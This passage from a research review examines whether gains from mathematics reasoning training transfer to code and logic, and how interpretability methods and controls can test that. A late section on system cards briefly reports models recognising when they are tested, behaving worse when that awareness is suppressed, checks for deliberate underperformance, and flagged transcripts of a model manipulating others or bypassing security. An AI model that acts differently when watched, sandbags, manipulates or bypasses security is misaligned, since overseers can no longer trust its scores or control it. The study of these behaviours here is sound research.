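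Averaging is a concern in the arithmetic study because the numeric circuit combines problems with two and three terms, with and without carrying, and Sun's results suggest several groups within addition alone. Each problem's loading partly compensates because it varies between problems. But a problem could have a high loading by using only one of several mechanisms in the averaged circuit.

### Shared units may do different work

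Some parts of a model are active in nearly everything it does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models at two levels of detail. The coarse circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs. With the main method, removing a different task's coarse circuit lowered accuracy on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The coarse circuits for addition and for school science questions overlapped substantially. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six tasks were whole MLPs, which probably carry out general processing.

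At the level of individual MLP units, removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's, and circuits for unrelated tasks shared almost no units. De Varda and colleagues also worked at this level, so the overlap they found between formats is unlikely to come only from units that every task needs. That explanation is harder to rule out in studies that compare circuits of attention heads before and after training.

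The finer circuits vary between examples and between scoring methods. In Li and Subramani's study, the units that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically covered only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Their two methods of scoring units produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.16, about the same as the overlap between digits and English words in the arithmetic study. The two studies define circuits differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the scoring method can alter a circuit as much as changing the format of the problem.

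Even a unit that affects answers in two formats may not take part in the calculation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen units had nearly the same effect on rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other questions, almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly constant. The model's preference for the right answer depended on these units being on, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

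In a second experiment, on two-step questions, Yavuz found groups of 12 units that did depend on the question. Copying in their activations from the first step often made the model answer that step instead of the whole question. The groups worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on others. In many cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. The experiments were small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

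Attribution patching would exclude constant units like those in the first experiment, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between a unit's activations on the two prompts, which is zero for a constant unit. But the two prompts in the arithmetic study differ only in their signs. A unit that only registers whether the problem is an addition or a subtraction would have different activations on them, and it could score highly in both digits and words without calculating anything. This would also fit the asymmetry in the results, since a model that doesn't recognise the operation will almost certainly fail, but recognising it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify which units two formats share but not what those units compute.

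### The gap between formats and training

The arithmetic study varies the surface format of problems given to base models and doesn't compare models before and after reasoning training. Models with more circuit overlap tend to do better on problems written in words, but these correlations don't show that training which increases a model's overlap would improve its accuracy, or that an improvement in digits would spread to words in proportion to the overlap.

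The change from digits to words is also much smaller than the change from mathematics to another subject. De Varda and colleagues suggest applying their method to other cases where a model does well in one format and badly in another, such as popular and rare programming languages, but these would still be cases of one skill in two forms. When training on mathematics improves a model's performance on logic puzzles, nobody knows in advance which steps the two tasks share, so it is unclear how much overlap to expect even if the gain is general.

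The models in the study also answered immediately, and the method examined only the token position just before the answer. Reasoning training mainly changes what a model writes over hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers. It might leave a circuit for adding two numbers unchanged while making the model much better at deciding when to add them.

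## How can internal evidence be combined with a transfer test?

To learn whether a change from reasoning training carries a gain from one subject to another, researchers have to train a model, test it on subjects it hasn't practised, and intervene on the parts that changed. Suppose they train a base model on mathematics alone with reinforcement learning, then test it on code and logic. The transfer test shows whether scores in those subjects rise, and the intervention shows whether the change behind the mathematics gain also caused any rise.

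### A procedure for one model

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Before training, choose the benchmarks and write down how large a rise will count as transfer. Include problems at several distances from the training data.
2. Train several copies of the model with different random seeds. Train another copy with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness.
3. Score every copy on the whole of each benchmark. Show the base model a few solved examples first, so that it knows the answer format.
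4. Find the changed features or units that produce the mathematics gain, using only half of the mathematics questions.
5. Fix that set, and write down what resetting it should do to the code and logic scores.
6. Return the set to its state in the base model and measure all the scores again, with the other half of the mathematics questions. Do the same with random sets of equal size.
7. Copy the chosen set into the base model and see whether its scores rise.

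A crosscoder for step 4 needs training text from all three subjects, or it may have few features for code and logic. The reasoning text in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, for example, covered mathematics, science and code. Only the choice of features has to be limited to mathematics.

The result of step 6 is easiest to read as a share of the gain:

share lost = (trained score − score after reset) / (trained score − base score)

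Here is an invented set of results, in percent:

| Test | Base | Trained | Chosen set reset | Random sets reset (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 70 | 55 | 68 |
| Code | 30 | 40 | 33 | 39 |
| Logic | 20 | 28 | 27 | 27 |

Resetting the chosen set removes 75% of the mathematics gain and 70% of the code gain, while resetting random sets removes about 10% of each. This suggests that the same change produces most of the gain in both subjects. In logic, resetting the chosen set removes no more of the gain than resetting random sets does, so the logic gain probably has another source.

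### Four possible results

The transfer test and the intervention can agree or disagree, and each combination has at least one rival explanation:

| Code and logic scores | Does the mathematics mechanism matter there? | Simplest reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Yes | The gain is general | The mechanism only formats or lengthens answers |
| Rise | No | Training improved each subject through a different change | Only answer formatting improved in code and logic |
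| Stay flat | Yes | The subjects share a step, but something else limits the scores | Training stopped before the gain could appear |
| Stay flat | No | The gain is narrow | The tests were too easy or too hard to show a gain |

If scores rise in all three subjects and resetting the mechanism lowers them, researchers should grade the answers again with a program that accepts any clear statement of the result. If resetting the mechanism no longer changes the scores, the mechanism was helping the model format its answers the way the first grader required. A mechanism that makes the model write out more steps is harder to classify. It can produce a real gain, but probably not in subjects where the base model already writes out its steps.

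If scores rise but the mechanism seems to matter only in mathematics, lenient grading again helps to detect a formatting change. The search may also have missed a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "overdetermination" when several mechanisms could each produce the same behaviour alone. Removing one then changes little, because another compensates. Resetting several candidates together would partly address this problem.

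If the code score stays flat, a reset has no overall gain to remove, so researchers must check individual answers. Suppose training turned 6 of every 100 code answers from wrong to right and another 6 from right to wrong. If the reset reverses most of these changes, the mechanism affects code, but it helps on some problems and harms others. As in the arithmetic study, using a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee a right answer. Longer training is also worth trying, because Ren and colleagues saw scores outside mathematics fall before they rose, though they were studying SFT.

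Flat scores on other benchmarks, combined with no shared mechanism, are the best evidence of a narrow gain, provided that the mathematics gain was large and those benchmarks had room for improvement.

### How much should an internal result count?

An invented probability example helps to show what the internal search adds. Let "general" mean that the gain extends to subjects nobody has tested yet, and start with a 50% chance that it does. Suppose researchers would find a shared mechanism in 90% of general cases and in 50% of narrow ones. Out of 200 such models, 100 have a general gain and 100 a narrow one. The search succeeds for 90 of the general cases and 50 of the narrow ones, so:

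chance that the gain is general, if the search succeeds = 90 / (90 + 50) ≈ 64%

chance that the gain is general, if the search fails = 10 / (10 + 50) ≈ 17%

Success raises the probability by only 14 points because this search succeeds so often when the gain is narrow. Failure lowers it by 33 points because general cases rarely fail. Both conclusions depend on the assumed rates:

| Mechanism found in general cases | Mechanism found in narrow cases | Chance of a general gain if found | If not found |
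|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A positive result is stronger evidence when the search rarely succeeds in narrow cases, which requires good controls. The strength of a negative result depends on how rarely the search misses a mechanism that is there. The 90% figure is probably optimistic for current methods, since a model can have several circuits for one task. At 60%, a failed search is much weaker evidence.

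The example also has to start from the probability after the transfer test. If higher code and logic scores have raised the probability of a general gain to 80%, then finding a shared mechanism at the original rates (90% for general gains and 50% for narrow ones) would raise it to 88%, and not finding one would lower it to 44%. This calculation assumes that the two tests provide independent evidence, which they may not. A formatting habit could raise scores in all three subjects and also be the shared mechanism that the search finds. The search might then succeed for 90% of the narrow gains that pass the transfer test, the same rate as for general gains, and the probability would stay at 80% whatever it found. Internal evidence therefore adds most when it can rule out rival explanations for the transfer result.

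### The minimum controls

Five controls would do the most to reduce false findings:

- Researchers should reset random sets of features or units as well as the chosen set, matching them for number, layer and typical activity. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of any disturbance for the effect of a particular mechanism.
- They should repeat the training with several seeds, and retrain the crosscoder with several seeds too. This prevents them from crediting mathematics training with a feature that appeared by accident in one run or one dictionary.
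- If they compare reinforcement learning with SFT, they should match the learning rates, or try a range of rates for both. Otherwise a difference in step size can look like a difference between the methods.
- They should measure effects on all the questions. As the study by Shi and colleagues showed, choosing questions on which training had turned a wrong answer into a right one guarantees the direction of the result.
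- They should locate the mechanism in mathematics and test it in code and logic, with the prediction written down first. If they choose features for being active in all three subjects, finding them in all three proves nothing.

The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the minimum for a test with B random draws as 1/(B + 1). With 20 sets, a chosen set that does more damage than every random one has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. That is low enough for one test at the 5% level, but testing both code and logic gives two chances of a false positive. With 39 sets, the minimum is 0.025 for each subject, which keeps the combined risk at 5%.

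*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* used a copy trained with meaningless rewards in a behavioural comparison. That copy is also a useful control for the internal search, because it goes through the same training procedure with rewards that don't favour better mathematics. If the search finds an equally convincing "reasoning mechanism" in it, the method is detecting something other than improved reasoning.

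### How interpretability methods produce false positives

These controls address errors that researchers have demonstrated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, an early language model, with its weights replaced by random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of activations still correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests would remove these weak correlations. Other effects are well above chance but no larger than in a random network, so researchers also need to compare the trained model directly with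 a random one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made that comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made random versions by redrawing every weight matrix with the same mean and variance. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and they scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially in the larger models. A feature with a high-scoring description therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything.

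However, many features in the random models responded to only one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract content. For a reasoning feature, the paraphrase test that Ma and colleagues used is more informative than a score for how easy the feature is to describe.

Sparse autoencoders can also score well when their feature directions are nearly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while the ordinary one scored 0.90 and 0.72. The causal editing test checks, for example, whether changing features can make the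 model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French.

This result is less damaging than it seems, because "close to random" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A unit-length direction can meet that limit and still have a learned perpendicular component as large as 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learned directions helped.

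Their results on artificial data are harder to dismiss. They built activations from 3,200 known features, and three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation. The recovered features were almost all the most common ones, so a dictionary could miss a mechanism that acts at a few decisive points in a long solution. The researchers didn't test crosscoders, but the same check would work on them.

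### When patching misleads

Interventions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a single direction can switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A small example shows how. Suppose a component has two activations, and later layers read only the second:

- On prompt A, the activations are (1, 0).
- On prompt B, they are (−1, 0).

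The first number distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both prompts. Now patch the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from A into B. The prompts' positions along it are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds the difference, √2, times the direction:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. A researcher might conclude that the diagonal direction carries the difference between A and B, although the second number played no part in the model's original answers. Copying the whole activation from A would expose the error, because it would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

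Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models, in one task about choosing a name and another about recalling facts. They also found a direction that did represent the relevant information, and confirmed this with further experiments. Patching can therefore work, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that it has. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP.

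Step 7 of the procedure could have the same problem, because adding a reasoning direction to a base model might raise its scores through a pathway that the trained model never uses. Resetting a single direction can also disturb a dormant pathway, so researchers should reset the whole component that contains the direction as well. If resetting the component has no effect, either the direction is misleading or another component has compensated.

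### What developers use model diffing for

AI developers have some of the access that this procedure needs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests, has a section on model diffing. Researchers compared several post-training checkpoints and examined the sparse autoencoder features whose activations had risen or fallen most. They found that features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active in tests of honesty, while features for AI in science fiction had become less active in tests of whether the model would misbehave as an agent. They used these changes to judge the model's conduct, not to test whether a gain in one subject extends to others.

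The same card does contain an example of internal evidence for very narrow learning. The correct answer to a geometry problem was 24, but the training label was mistakenly 48, so the model was rewarded for that answer. The model repeatedly worked out 24 and then wrote 48. Researchers traced its answer to a feature promoting "48" that was already active while the model read the problem, which supports the idea that it had memorised the label. If the label had been right, the same memorisation would have looked like success at geometry. This is only one problem, but it shows how looking inside a model can reveal whether a correct answer was memorised or worked out.

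Other uses concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The Opus 4.6 card notes that the same kind of diffing had found a sharp increase in this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the relevant features, the model mentioned being tested less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use.

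This could matter for transfer tests, since a model that behaves differently when tested may get misleading scores. The Opus 4.6 card reports a check of this kind on two sets of biology questions. Suppressing features for test awareness or refusal had no significant effect on the scores, so the researchers found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks, but the breadth of such a gain is hard to judge from scores alone. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a separate summary of that card, Anthropic used features to flag unusual training transcripts, including some in which the model manipulated others or bypassed security. This again uses internal evidence to study conduct.

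### Who can run the experiment?

The full procedure needs the weights from just before and just after the mathematics training. Outsiders don't have these for leading closed models. For many open models, they have only the final weights, or the base and final weights with several kinds of training in between, so a difference between the two may have nothing to do with mathematics.

Researchers can avoid this by training an open model themselves, and some interpretability tools are already openly available. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides them for the whole Gemma 3 family. But the interventions on open models discussed so far used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and crosscoder studies have often used smaller ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, compared models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, using 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. These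 results may not hold for much larger models, because pretraining may have given those models different mechanisms to reuse.

Computing time also limits the controls. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train each autoencoder on a single layer of a 2-billion-parameter model. Random sets can use an existing dictionary, but each set requires new answers from the model. With three benchmarks of 500 questions each, 39 random sets mean 58,500 further answers for each trained copy, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per answer.

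Long answers also make the search harder. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. The more features researchers examine, the more will match the scores by chance.

Researchers who don't have the models' weights can still run the transfer test and search more widely for differences in behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes simple AI agents that write their own prompts to find and check differences between two models. Such an agent might find that mathematics training had improved performance in a subject nobody had thought to test, though it couldn't identify the internal change responsible.
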